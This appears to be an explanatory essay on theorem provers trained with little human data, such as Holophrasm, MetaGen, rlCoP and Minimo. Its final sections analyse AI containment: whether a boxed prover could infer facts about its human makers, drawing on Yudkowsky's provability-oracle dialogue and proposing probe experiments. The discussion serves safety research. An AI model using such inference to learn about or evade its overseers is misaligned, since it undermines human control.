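                 4 = 2 + (1 + 1)
```

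The first of these equations follows from another theorem, that if two things are equal, adding each to the same number gives equal results. This leaves only 2 = 1 + 1 to prove, which is set.mm's definition of 2.

The second equation takes more work. Set.mm defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 3 as 2 + 1, so 4 is (2 + 1) + 1. Moving the brackets requires the associative law, which in set.mm applies only to complex numbers, so the proof must also cite the facts that 1 and 2 are complex numbers. The whole proof has ten steps, while in Lean `rfl` proves the same statement in one.

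In the first step, the goal 2 + 2 = 4 determines *A* and *C* but not *B*, so a prover that works backwards has to come up with 2 + (1 + 1) itself, out of infinitely many possible expressions.

Substitution also needs a condition to stop it from producing false statements. In set theory, some *x* is different from *y*, but replacing *y* with *x* would give the false statement "some *x* is different from *x*". The author of such a theorem therefore declares *x* and *y* distinct, and a verifier rejects any step that replaces them with expressions that share a variable. The new theorem must also declare each variable in one replacement distinct from each variable in the other.

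### Why Metamath proofs are long

Metamath has no tactic like `norm_num`, so a proof has to spell out every use of the associative law and every check that something is a number. This helps explain GPT-f's low miniF2F score in Metamath.

Metamath's set.mm library has many shortcut theorems that do some of what tactics do in Lean. For example, `eqtr4i` saves a step by combining two facts about equality, that it can be reversed and that it can be chained.

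Researchers have also added a little automation of their own. A complete Metamath proof must show that each expression is grammatical, but GPT-f and the prover built by Lample and colleagues both leave this to a parser. Lample and colleagues' parser also fills in any substitution that follows from the goal, so in the example their model would only have to write *B*.

### Learning from human Metamath proofs

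Daniel Whalen's Holophrasm, from 2016, learned from the human proofs in set.mm. It has three neural networks. One estimates whether a goal is provable, one ranks the theorems that might apply, and one writes the missing substitutions. Pierre, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2023), in *The Mathematical Game*, describe how it searches. Like `aesop`, it builds an AND/OR tree, but with library theorems in place of rules. Holophrasm can't list every possible substitution, so it adds a few more options each time it returns to a goal. It chooses among them with this formula:

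```
score = total value / (visits + 1)
      + 0.5 × predicted probability / (visits + 1)
      + √( log(visits to the goal) / (visits + 1) )
```

The first part favours steps that have gone well so far, the second favours steps the network recommends, and the third favours steps the search has rarely tried. People chose this balance, including the 0.5.

Pierre and colleagues tried other formulas on 200 of Holophrasm's test theorems. With a standard formula from game-playing programs, they proved 136 in one minute per theorem. With their best combination, they proved 144 in four minutes per theorem, though they had tuned it on the same 200 theorems. They also ran a simpler search that considered a fixed number of options at each goal. When they raised this number from two to nine, the search proved 117 theorems instead of 78, so the networks often ranked a useful theorem well below the top.

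A prover's speed also affected how many theorems it could prove. The original Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 test theorems. Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, trained their own version on the same human proofs, and it proved 557. They attribute the improvement to running it on graphics processors. Each attempt was limited to five minutes, so a faster program could search further.

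Larger models did better still. Wang and Deng cite an early result of 29.2 percent for GPT-f, while Lample and colleagues cite 56.5 percent. Lample and colleagues' own prover, HyperTree Proof Search, reached 65.4 percent after learning from human proofs. It then practised on the test theorems it had failed to prove, without seeing their human proofs, and reached 82.6 percent. Because it had practised on those theorems, the 82.6 percent doesn't measure how well it would do on new ones.

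### Inventing theorems to learn from

Wang and Deng wanted to know whether synthetic proofs could replace human ones. Their program, MetaGen, works forward by picking a theorem from the library and looking for expressions that fit its hypotheses. If those expressions already have proofs, it joins the proofs together. For example, MetaGen can combine a proof that *x*² = 1 and *x* > 0 imply *x* = 1 with a proof that *x*³ > 0 implies *x* > 0. The result is a proof that *x*² = 1 and *x*³ > 0 imply *x* = 1.

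MetaGen restricts the hypotheses it uses, because otherwise it could produce theorems that assume 1 = 2. Such theorems are valid, since anything follows from a false assumption, but they are of little use for training a prover.

Wang and Deng trained Holophrasm with different amounts of human material. These are the numbers of test theorems it proved, out of 2,720:

| Human proofs in training | Human proofs only | With MetaGen's proofs added |
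|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 357 |
| 10% | 454 | 472 |
| 20% | 476 | – |
| 100% | 557 | 600 |

An untrained prover proved the 219 theorems in the first row. Another version, which also had no proofs to learn from, picked library theorems by their similarity to the goal and proved 312, so MetaGen's contribution in that row is closer to 45 theorems than to 138. About 2,200 human proofs improved the prover more than 300,000 synthetic theorems did.

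The prover proved 357 theorems when MetaGen learned to produce theorems that a classifier couldn't tell apart from human ones, and 346 when MetaGen produced theorems at random, so imitating human theorems helped only slightly. But the prover could use human-written theorems in every version of the experiment, including the one with no human proofs.

### HOL Light without human proofs

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a prover in HOL Light, which has tactics. The prover practised on 10,214 human-written theorems without seeing the human proofs. At each step, it chose a tactic and which of about 10,000 earlier theorems to use with it.

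At first, the prover quickly ran out of theorems it could prove, so it had nothing new to learn from. Bansal and colleagues added suggestions from a method that search engines use to find relevant documents. It ranks theorems higher if they share rare symbols with the goal. If a symbol appears in *n* of *N* theorems, its weight is log(*N*/*n*). A symbol in 10 of 10,000 theorems has a weight of 6.9, while a symbol in half of them has a weight of 0.7.

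| What the prover learned from | Unseen theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Its own proofs, without the suggestions | 7.0% |
| Its own proofs, with the suggestions | 56.3% |
| Human proofs and its own, with the suggestions | 59.9% |

Removing the human proofs therefore lowered performance by only 3.6 percentage points. The prover that learned from its own proofs also beat the one that only imitated people, but producing its training data took more than 25 years of processor time, spread over 2,000 processors.

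HOL Light's tactics made this kind of exploration practical. The tactic `MESON`, which searches for a proof automatically, still succeeded 97 percent of the time when researchers added four irrelevant theorems to a call that had worked. With 32 extra theorems and a one-second limit, it succeeded only 6 percent of the time. The prover could therefore include a few wrong guesses in a call, and the call would usually still work. Before the prover learned from a successful proof, the software removed any theorems the proof didn't need.

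### Learning to guide a first-order prover

Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, removed tactics as well. Their system, rlCoP, is based on a prover for first-order logic so small that its core fits in seven lines of code. It assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the facts and the goal are these:

```
P(0)
if P(x), then P(x + 1)
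to prove: P(2)
```

If *P*(2) is false, then *P*(1) must be false, and so must *P*(0), which contradicts the first fact. But a prover that starts from *P*(0) could derive *P*(1), *P*(2), *P*(3) and so on forever without detecting the contradiction at *P*(2). The usual safeguard is to try all short proofs before longer ones. Kaliszyk and colleagues removed this safeguard and let the prover learn which steps to avoid.

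They trained rlCoP on 29,272 problems from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, and tested it on 3,252 others. Each version could take 200,000 steps per problem:

| Version | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| Standard version, short proofs first | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after training | 1,624 |

The trained prover solved 42 percent more problems than the standard version, but each of its steps took about four times as long, so the gain would be smaller if both ran for the same amount of time.

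Kaliszyk and colleagues say that rlCoP uses practically no domain heuristics. That is accurate for its proof rules, but people selected the problems and designed the features it learns from, such as the number of open goals and the size of the largest one. Neural networks that read the formulas directly did no better than these hand-made features. People also supplied the estimate of progress that rlCoP used in the first round, before it had learned anything, which was 0.95 to the power of the number of open goals.

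### Theorem proving as a game

*Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic* (Purgał and Kaliszyk, 2022) uses no human theorems in training. It turns theorem proving into a two-player game in which the first player constructs a theorem and wins if the second fails to prove it.

The first player starts with an empty statement and applies the rules of the logic, which gradually fill it in. In the simplified example below, "*A* ⊢ *B*" means that *B* follows from *A*:

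```
rule used                                statement so far
(none)                                   X
to prove B → C, assume B and prove C     A ⊢ B → C
an assumption proves itself              A ⊢ B → B
```

The same neural network plays both sides of a game in which the first player constructs a theorem and the second tries to prove it. Every theorem constructed this way has a proof, because constructing it amounts to proving it. If the second player loses, it can learn from the first player's moves.

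A game like this can go wrong if the first player finds theorems that are easy to construct but nearly impossible to prove. Purgał and Kaliszyk give the example of a hash function, which scrambles its input. The first player can pick an input, scramble it and state as a theorem that some input gives this output. Finding that input from the output alone is extremely hard, so the first player could win every game with such theorems while the second learned nothing useful. This didn't happen in their experiments, but in one kind of proof system the first player couldn't make theorems that were hard enough, so the second won every game and training stopped making progress.

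They tested the game against training on a million randomly generated games, using problems written by people. The game did better in six of ten settings, random training did better in three, and the two tied in one. The largest difference was in S5, a logic of necessity and possibility, where the game led to 24 solved problems and random training to 4. In linear logic, random training led to 37 solved problems and the game to 34. The game's scores come from the training round that did best on the test problems, which probably overstates its performance slightly.

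### Minimo: from axioms to conjectures

Purgał and Kaliszyk's first player can only make theorems that it can already prove, but Minimo makes conjectures that may be false. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues gave Minimo the axioms of one subject at a time and had it write its own problems. A single language model writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. It has about 8.45 million parameters, reads one character at a time, and starts with random weights.

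A model with random weights would normally write gibberish, so the software allows only characters that can lead to a valid statement. In Minimo's arithmetic, `z` means 0, `s` means "the number after", and the operation comes first:

```
typed so far       what may follow
(= (+              a number
(= (+ z            a number
(= (+ z z)         a number
(= (+ z z) z)      nothing, since 0 + 0 = 0 is complete
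```

The model could also have written `(= (+ z z) (s z))`, which means 0 + 0 = 1. The software guarantees that a conjecture makes sense, but not that it is true. It discards any conjecture that isn't finished after 150 tokens, which happens less than 10 percent of the time.

Minimo then tries to prove each conjecture in Peano, a small proof environment based on a logic similar to Lean's. At every step, Peano supplies a finite list of actions, including forward and backward steps, so the model scores actions instead of writing tactics. Each search can expand up to 1,000 positions.

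When a search succeeds, Minimo measures the theorem's difficulty by the probability the model gave to the steps of the proof. If the model gave three steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole proof has a probability of 0.01. In each batch, the least likely 10 percent of proofs count as hard, the most likely half as trivial, and the rest as easy. The model trains on statements with these labels, and Minimo then prompts it to generate hard ones. As the model gets better at proving theorems, it has to generate harder conjectures to get the same label.

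### Learning from failed searches

At the start, Minimo proves only 10 to 20 percent of its conjectures. To learn from its failed attempts, it looks for other statements it proved during the search. For example, it may fail to prove 2 + 1 = 0 but derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. It then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal, removes the steps that this proof doesn't need, and trains on the result. It does this only for statements it hasn't proved before, so that it doesn't keep training on 0 = 0. A round of searches can produce hundreds of new theorems this way.

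Without this relabelling, Minimo's conjectures became too easy. In arithmetic, it proved a rapidly growing share of them, but mostly because it was adding unnecessary assumptions to trivial conclusions such as 0 = 0. The rising success rate alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of progress.

Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo for five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three subjects. The proofs of its own conjectures became longer:

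| Subject | Average steps, first to last round | Longest proof, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |
| Groups | 2.67 to 5.00 | 4 to 9 |

They also tested Minimo on theorems from a logic textbook and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. It solved more of these as training went on, although it had never trained on them. Only the final version proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1. As in the earlier Lean example, the definition of addition makes the second number, *m*, the right one for induction. Minimo's proof of the main case took 12 steps, compared with 7 in a human proof.

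Minimo made this progress from random weights, in at most 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, but the mathematics is very elementary. The Natural Number Game levels were limited to those a player can reasonably solve without earlier theorems, because Minimo starts every proof from the axioms.

### Why a growing library matters

Minimo never adds a theorem to its library, so it can't use one result to prove the next. Suppose each theorem in a series uses the previous one twice. If a prover can cite earlier theorems, the tenth proof can be as short as the first. Minimo would have to write out the previous proof at each use, so each proof would be about twice as long as the one before, and the tenth would contain 512 copies of the first.

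Minimo therefore makes its conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. In the last round for groups, the conjecture with the longest proof would interest few mathematicians. It was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))), where *e* is the element that changes nothing when combined with another.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) rewards longer statements, using length as a simple measure of complexity. Its agents look for patterns in mathematical data instead of starting from axioms. Minimo's results suggest that length is a poor guide to a theorem's value.

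More recent designs let the library grow. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) outlines an agent that turns frequently repeated parts of proofs into new definitions and lemmas, and may drop ones no longer worth keeping. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) presents an agent that starts with only the basic rules of a formal system and builds its own library of theorems. Whenever its search reaches a theorem, the steps so far become an example of how to prove it. The agent found tens of thousands of theorems and proved some benchmark problems written by people. The number of theorems is little evidence of their depth, since any set of axioms has endless easy consequences, but the benchmark proofs show that at least some of what the agent learned was useful for problems that people chose.

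### What people still supplied

None of these systems is free of human choices:

| System | Training material and form of statements | Possible actions | Search and measure of difficulty or progress | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holophrasm, GPT-f, HyperTree Proof Search | Human theorems and proofs in Metamath's notation | Choose a library theorem and its substitutions | Tree search guided by learned estimates | Theorems from set.mm |
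| MetaGen | Human theorems, with 0 to 100% of their proofs | Same | Holophrasm's search, sometimes with a reward for resembling human theorems | Theorems from set.mm |
| Bansal and colleagues | Human theorems in HOL Light | Choose a tactic and earlier theorems | Breadth-first search, with suggestions based on rare symbols | Theorems from HOL Light |
| rlCoP | Mizar problems translated into first-order logic | Connect a goal to a fact or an earlier goal | Tree search with hand-made features | Mizar problems |
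| Purgał and Kaliszyk | Rules of a logic and a format for statements | Choose a rule | Tree search, with a reward for stumping the other player | Human problems |
| Minimo | Axioms and a grammar for statements | Choose from Peano's list | Tree search, with difficulty based on the probability of the proof | A textbook and a game |

Even a file of axioms can include advice about how to search for a proof. Minimo's axiom files label induction "backward" and the rules for addition "forward". Poesia and colleagues don't explain these labels, but they appear to set the direction in which Peano applies each axiom. A person who wrote them would be passing on some experience of proving theorems. The axioms for groups also include a rule that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which is true only of some groups, so Minimo was trained on an easier subject than the name suggests.

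### Possible in small domains, not yet competitive

A prover can train without human theorems or proofs. Minimo and the system by Purgał and Kaliszyk both did this, and both got better at solving problems that people had written. The claim covers only what the prover trains on, though, because people designed everything in the other columns of the table.

There is no good evidence yet that such provers can compete with the best ones. The most impressive theorem Minimo has proved is an early exercise for people learning Lean, while the best provers can solve nearly all the problems in a Putnam competition. STP and SGS invent their own problems, as Minimo does, but only after learning from human text.

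This comparison isn't a fair test of the idea behind Minimo, because Minimo is tiny and attempted only 1,000 of its own conjectures per run. The leading provers have far more parameters and computing power. Nobody seems to have published a test of a prover trained only from axioms at a similar scale, so the limits of this approach are unknown. More computing power alone probably wouldn't be enough for Minimo in its current form, because proofs can become exponentially longer without a growing library. Peano also slows down when the library is large, because it has to list every possible action.

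Human proofs may be easier to replace than human theorems. Bansal and colleagues' prover did almost as well without human proofs, but it still practised on thousands of human theorems, arranged so that earlier ones could help with later ones. People had already decided which facts were worth proving and which were worth remembering. Minimo had to choose which statements to prove and had no way to choose which to remember. A direct test would keep the tactics and computing time of Bansal and colleagues' prover the same, but replace the human theorems with a library that another program had built from the axioms.

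## What a prover could infer about people and machines

Minimo never read a sentence about people, but people wrote its axioms, its grammar and its list of actions. Someone who wanted a prover that knew nothing about people would have to deal with this argument:

1. The developers keep the prover ignorant of people by leaving human text out of its training data.
2. People made the environment in which it trains.
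3. A capable enough reasoner can infer facts about makers from the things they made.
4. The developers therefore can't assume that the prover is ignorant of people.

Leaving human text out of a prover's training data doesn't rule out the prover learning something about people, though this doesn't show that it has. The point matters only for provers trained from scratch, since a pretrained language model has already been trained on text about people.

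*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about AI safety by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, contains a brief version of the argument. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and to tell it nothing about its hardware or about humans. Bob warns that the AI could still "deduce an awful lot" from its own code. Alice doesn't dispute this, and instead proposes limiting the AI's answer to a few bits, and eventually to one. In her last design, the AI uses the standard axioms of set theory to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance, and a verifier outputs 0 or 1.

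By this point Alice no longer relies on keeping the AI ignorant, since a one-bit answer limits what it can tell people regardless of what it knows. Bob's warning is a single line in an unfinished part of the dialogue (Arbital, which hosted it, has a note there to "finish the conversation"), and he doesn't explain what the AI would deduce or how. He is also talking about the AI's own code, but Minimo has access only to goals and actions, not its own program. For a prover like this, the warning would have to apply to the environment.

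### How much a little data can reveal

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people can infer a lot from very little data. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a message that gives humanity about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. People work out that the bits form a grid, and some suspect that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Much later, the senders try to teach them the word "rock", and people conclude from the clumsy lesson that the senders aren't very bright. This section is about the same kind of inference, from a design choice to the designers.

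Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits:

- One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.
- A repetitive message contains no more information than a compressed version of it.
- A bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

He argues that these limits are much higher than people imagine. If a reasoner has 1,000 equally likely explanations, about ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no clues are enough to find the right one. Lean contains far more than ten human choices, but a prover sees the same ones repeatedly, such as the 20 or so templates behind most error messages. The thousandth "unknown identifier" message reveals almost nothing new about its author. Much of the rest of what a prover sees has no connection with Lean's makers. For example, any sound system that can express 2 + 2 = 4 should prove it, whoever built the system.

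The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that a real system comes anywhere near the limits. The characters who read the message are also very different from a prover. They are a civilization of scientists who spend decades studying it because they want to know where it came from.

### Training rewards proofs

A prover, by contrast, is rewarded for proving theorems. Every goal it reads can contain information about its makers, but the prover may never learn that information, because doing so wouldn't help it prove more theorems.

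In *Passport*, Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues (2022) built provers for Rocq that use the names people give to variables and theorems. They found that `hd` and `tl` consistently refer to the head and tail of a list. A prover that learns this human naming habit can choose better tactics, but it doesn't need to learn that a head is part of a body.

Training could sometimes reward something closer to knowledge about people. AlphaProof had to try to disprove statements as well as prove them, and a statement from a textbook is more likely to be true than a random one. A prover that could recognize which statements people had written would waste less time. But it could recognize them by what the formulas have in common, without any idea of what a person is.

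This objection is strong against a network as small as Minimo's but weaker against a much larger prover, which might develop a general ability to explain patterns, including ones that never helped it earn a reward. Nobody knows whether training on formal proofs alone would produce such an ability.

### Many histories fit the same convention

Suppose a prover does wonder about its makers. Lean prints numbers in base ten, and one possible reason is that the makers count on ten fingers. Say the prover gives this idea a probability of 1 percent and thinks base ten is 20 times as likely if it's true:

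```
odds before:   1 to 99
odds after:    20 to 99
probability:   20 / 119  =  about 17%
```

That is a big increase from one convention, but the other explanations still add up to 83 percent. Makers with eight fingers, for example, might have inherited base ten from somebody else. A prover can't use base ten to distinguish between two histories that predict it equally well. The same problem occurs in Yudkowsky's story, where the five-dimensional theory competes with the theory that the grid encodes a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules). Both theories survive for ten years, until a second message fits only the five-dimensional one.

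A prover could combine many conventions, but they often aren't independent clues, because developers copy from earlier software.

The calculation also started with a hypothesis about fingers. If the prover had never thought of fingers, it would have had no 1 percent probability to increase. Similarly, only a reader who already has some hypotheses about machines would take Rocq's 63-bit integers as a sign that a machine reserves a bit.

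A prover might form the hypotheses through general reasoning. As Yudkowsky points out, Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them in physics, so mathematicians can come up with a structure before seeing anything that fits it. A prover could arrive at the idea of a machine in the same way, since programs, finite memories and running times are all mathematical objects. The idea of a person would be harder to reach, because nothing in the theory of computation suggests hands or the English language. A prover could probably infer more easily that something with a limited memory reads these goals than that a primate does.

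### What would count as evidence

Researchers could look for such knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. There seems to be no published experiment that probes a prover trained from scratch for facts about the makers of its environment. Tests of Minimo and similar systems measure which theorems those systems can prove.

A probe could easily give a misleading answer. If researchers trained some provers with the case labels `left` and `right` and others with random labels, and a probe could tell the two groups apart, this would show only that the networks encode the labels they were given. To show that a prover had inferred something, the probe would have to find something that the training data didn't display.

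Researchers could ask two teams with different habits to each build an environment with the same provable theorems. They would train provers from random weights on part of one team's environment, then test how well those provers predict the team's choices in the rest. If these provers did better than provers trained on the other team's work, they would have learned something about the source of the choices as well as the choices themselves. Running the same test on untrained networks would show how much of the success came from the probe. Even a clear success might mean only that the prover had learned to recognize two styles, without learning that anyone had produced them. If a network of Minimo's size failed, that would be weak evidence about what a more capable one could learn.

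### The Natural Number Game without readable names

Researchers have tested something easier, which is how well provers manage when human names disappear. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, used 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, which *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) calls a rite of passage for Lean beginners. A program scrambled the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. A simplified statement could change like this:

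```
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n
theorem kR4_vq (n : g7Wx) : pLz m0e n = n
```

The Obfuscated Natural Number Game has five levels of scrambling, from a few changed characters to completely random names. Each prompt contained the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of basic tactics, and the models couldn't use automation such as `simp`. Li tested five models, giving each one five attempts at every problem in the original game and at each level of scrambling.

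The table gives p-values, which measure how often differences at least this large would appear by chance if scrambling had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
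| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Reasoning, specialized in Lean | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

The general models lost accuracy, while the reasoning models largely kept theirs. All five took longer. Li concludes that the general models rely on the meanings of names, and that the reasoning models can work from logical structure but take longer to do so.

The evidence for the general models is fairly good. For the reasoning models, the lack of a significant drop doesn't rule one out, and GPT-5's result is close to the usual cutoff for significance. Some of the extra time may not be extra reasoning, since a language model usually splits a random string into more tokens than a familiar word.

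A second study suggests that reasoning doesn't fully protect a prover. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote miniF2F problems in equivalent ways, for example by turning "the size of *S* is 2" into "2 is the size of *S*". They also renamed the variables and hypotheses in some versions. These are the pass@1 scores of three reasoning provers on the test problems:

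| Prover | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 58.0% | 53.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 55.0% | 52.2% |

With 32 attempts per problem, the losses shrank to between 0.6 and 2 percentage points. These figures show that reasoning provers still depend somewhat on how a person happened to write a problem, but they don't isolate the effect of names, because most of the rewriting changed more than names.

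Neither study measured what a prover can infer about people. All the models had read human text before the tests, and Li acknowledges that a model might recognize ordinary arithmetic despite the random names, though no model mentioned doing so. Scrambling also leaves many human choices in place. The problems still build on one another in the order a teacher chose, so a careful observer might guess that somebody designed them as lessons.

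### What less exposure would cost

Renaming symbols is a poor way to hide people from a prover built on a language model. It can't remove what the model has already learned about them, and it can make the model slower or less accurate.

A prover trained from scratch has not learned English, so renaming may affect its performance very little. In *ENIGMA Anonymous* (2020), Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues trained programs to guide E, an automatic prover, without showing them any names. One version replaced each function's name with its number of inputs, so `plus` and every other two-input function became `f2`. With 10 seconds per problem, E alone solved 14,966 of 57,880 problems from the Mizar library. With this guidance, it solved 24,347, comparable to methods that used names. According to the survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024), the method "performed surprisingly well in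 practice", although its developers had meant it mainly as a baseline.

By contrast, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues found that three Rocq provers together proved 38 percent more theorems when they had fuller information about names. These provers imitated human proofs, and the names of related theorems often share parts, such as `posnat` in `posnatEq` and `posnatMult`. Names are therefore probably more useful to a prover that has to learn from human proofs or navigate a large human library. Consistently replacing each name with its own number would preserve some of this value, because the prover could still learn what number 512 does and would lose only the resemblance between names.

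Replacing error messages with codes should also do little harm to the performance of a prover that learns from its own failures, as long as the codes keep the location and the goal. Moving to a smaller system removes much more human design but lowers performance more, as GPT-f's low score in Metamath suggests.

The largest sacrifice comes before any of these steps, when developers give up pretraining, which the strongest Lean provers depend on. They would then lose little more by renaming the symbols and coding the errors, but both steps achieve almost nothing if developers keep pretraining.

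Knowing nothing about people would also limit a prover's uses. Bob objects that Alice's final design might be safe but would be useless to his research group, which rarely knows exactly which theorem it wants to prove and does most of its work thinking up theorems. A prover that knew nothing about people would have trouble helping with this because it couldn't tell which theorems they would care about. It would suit a narrower job where people have already decided what they want proved, such as proving that a program meets a specification.
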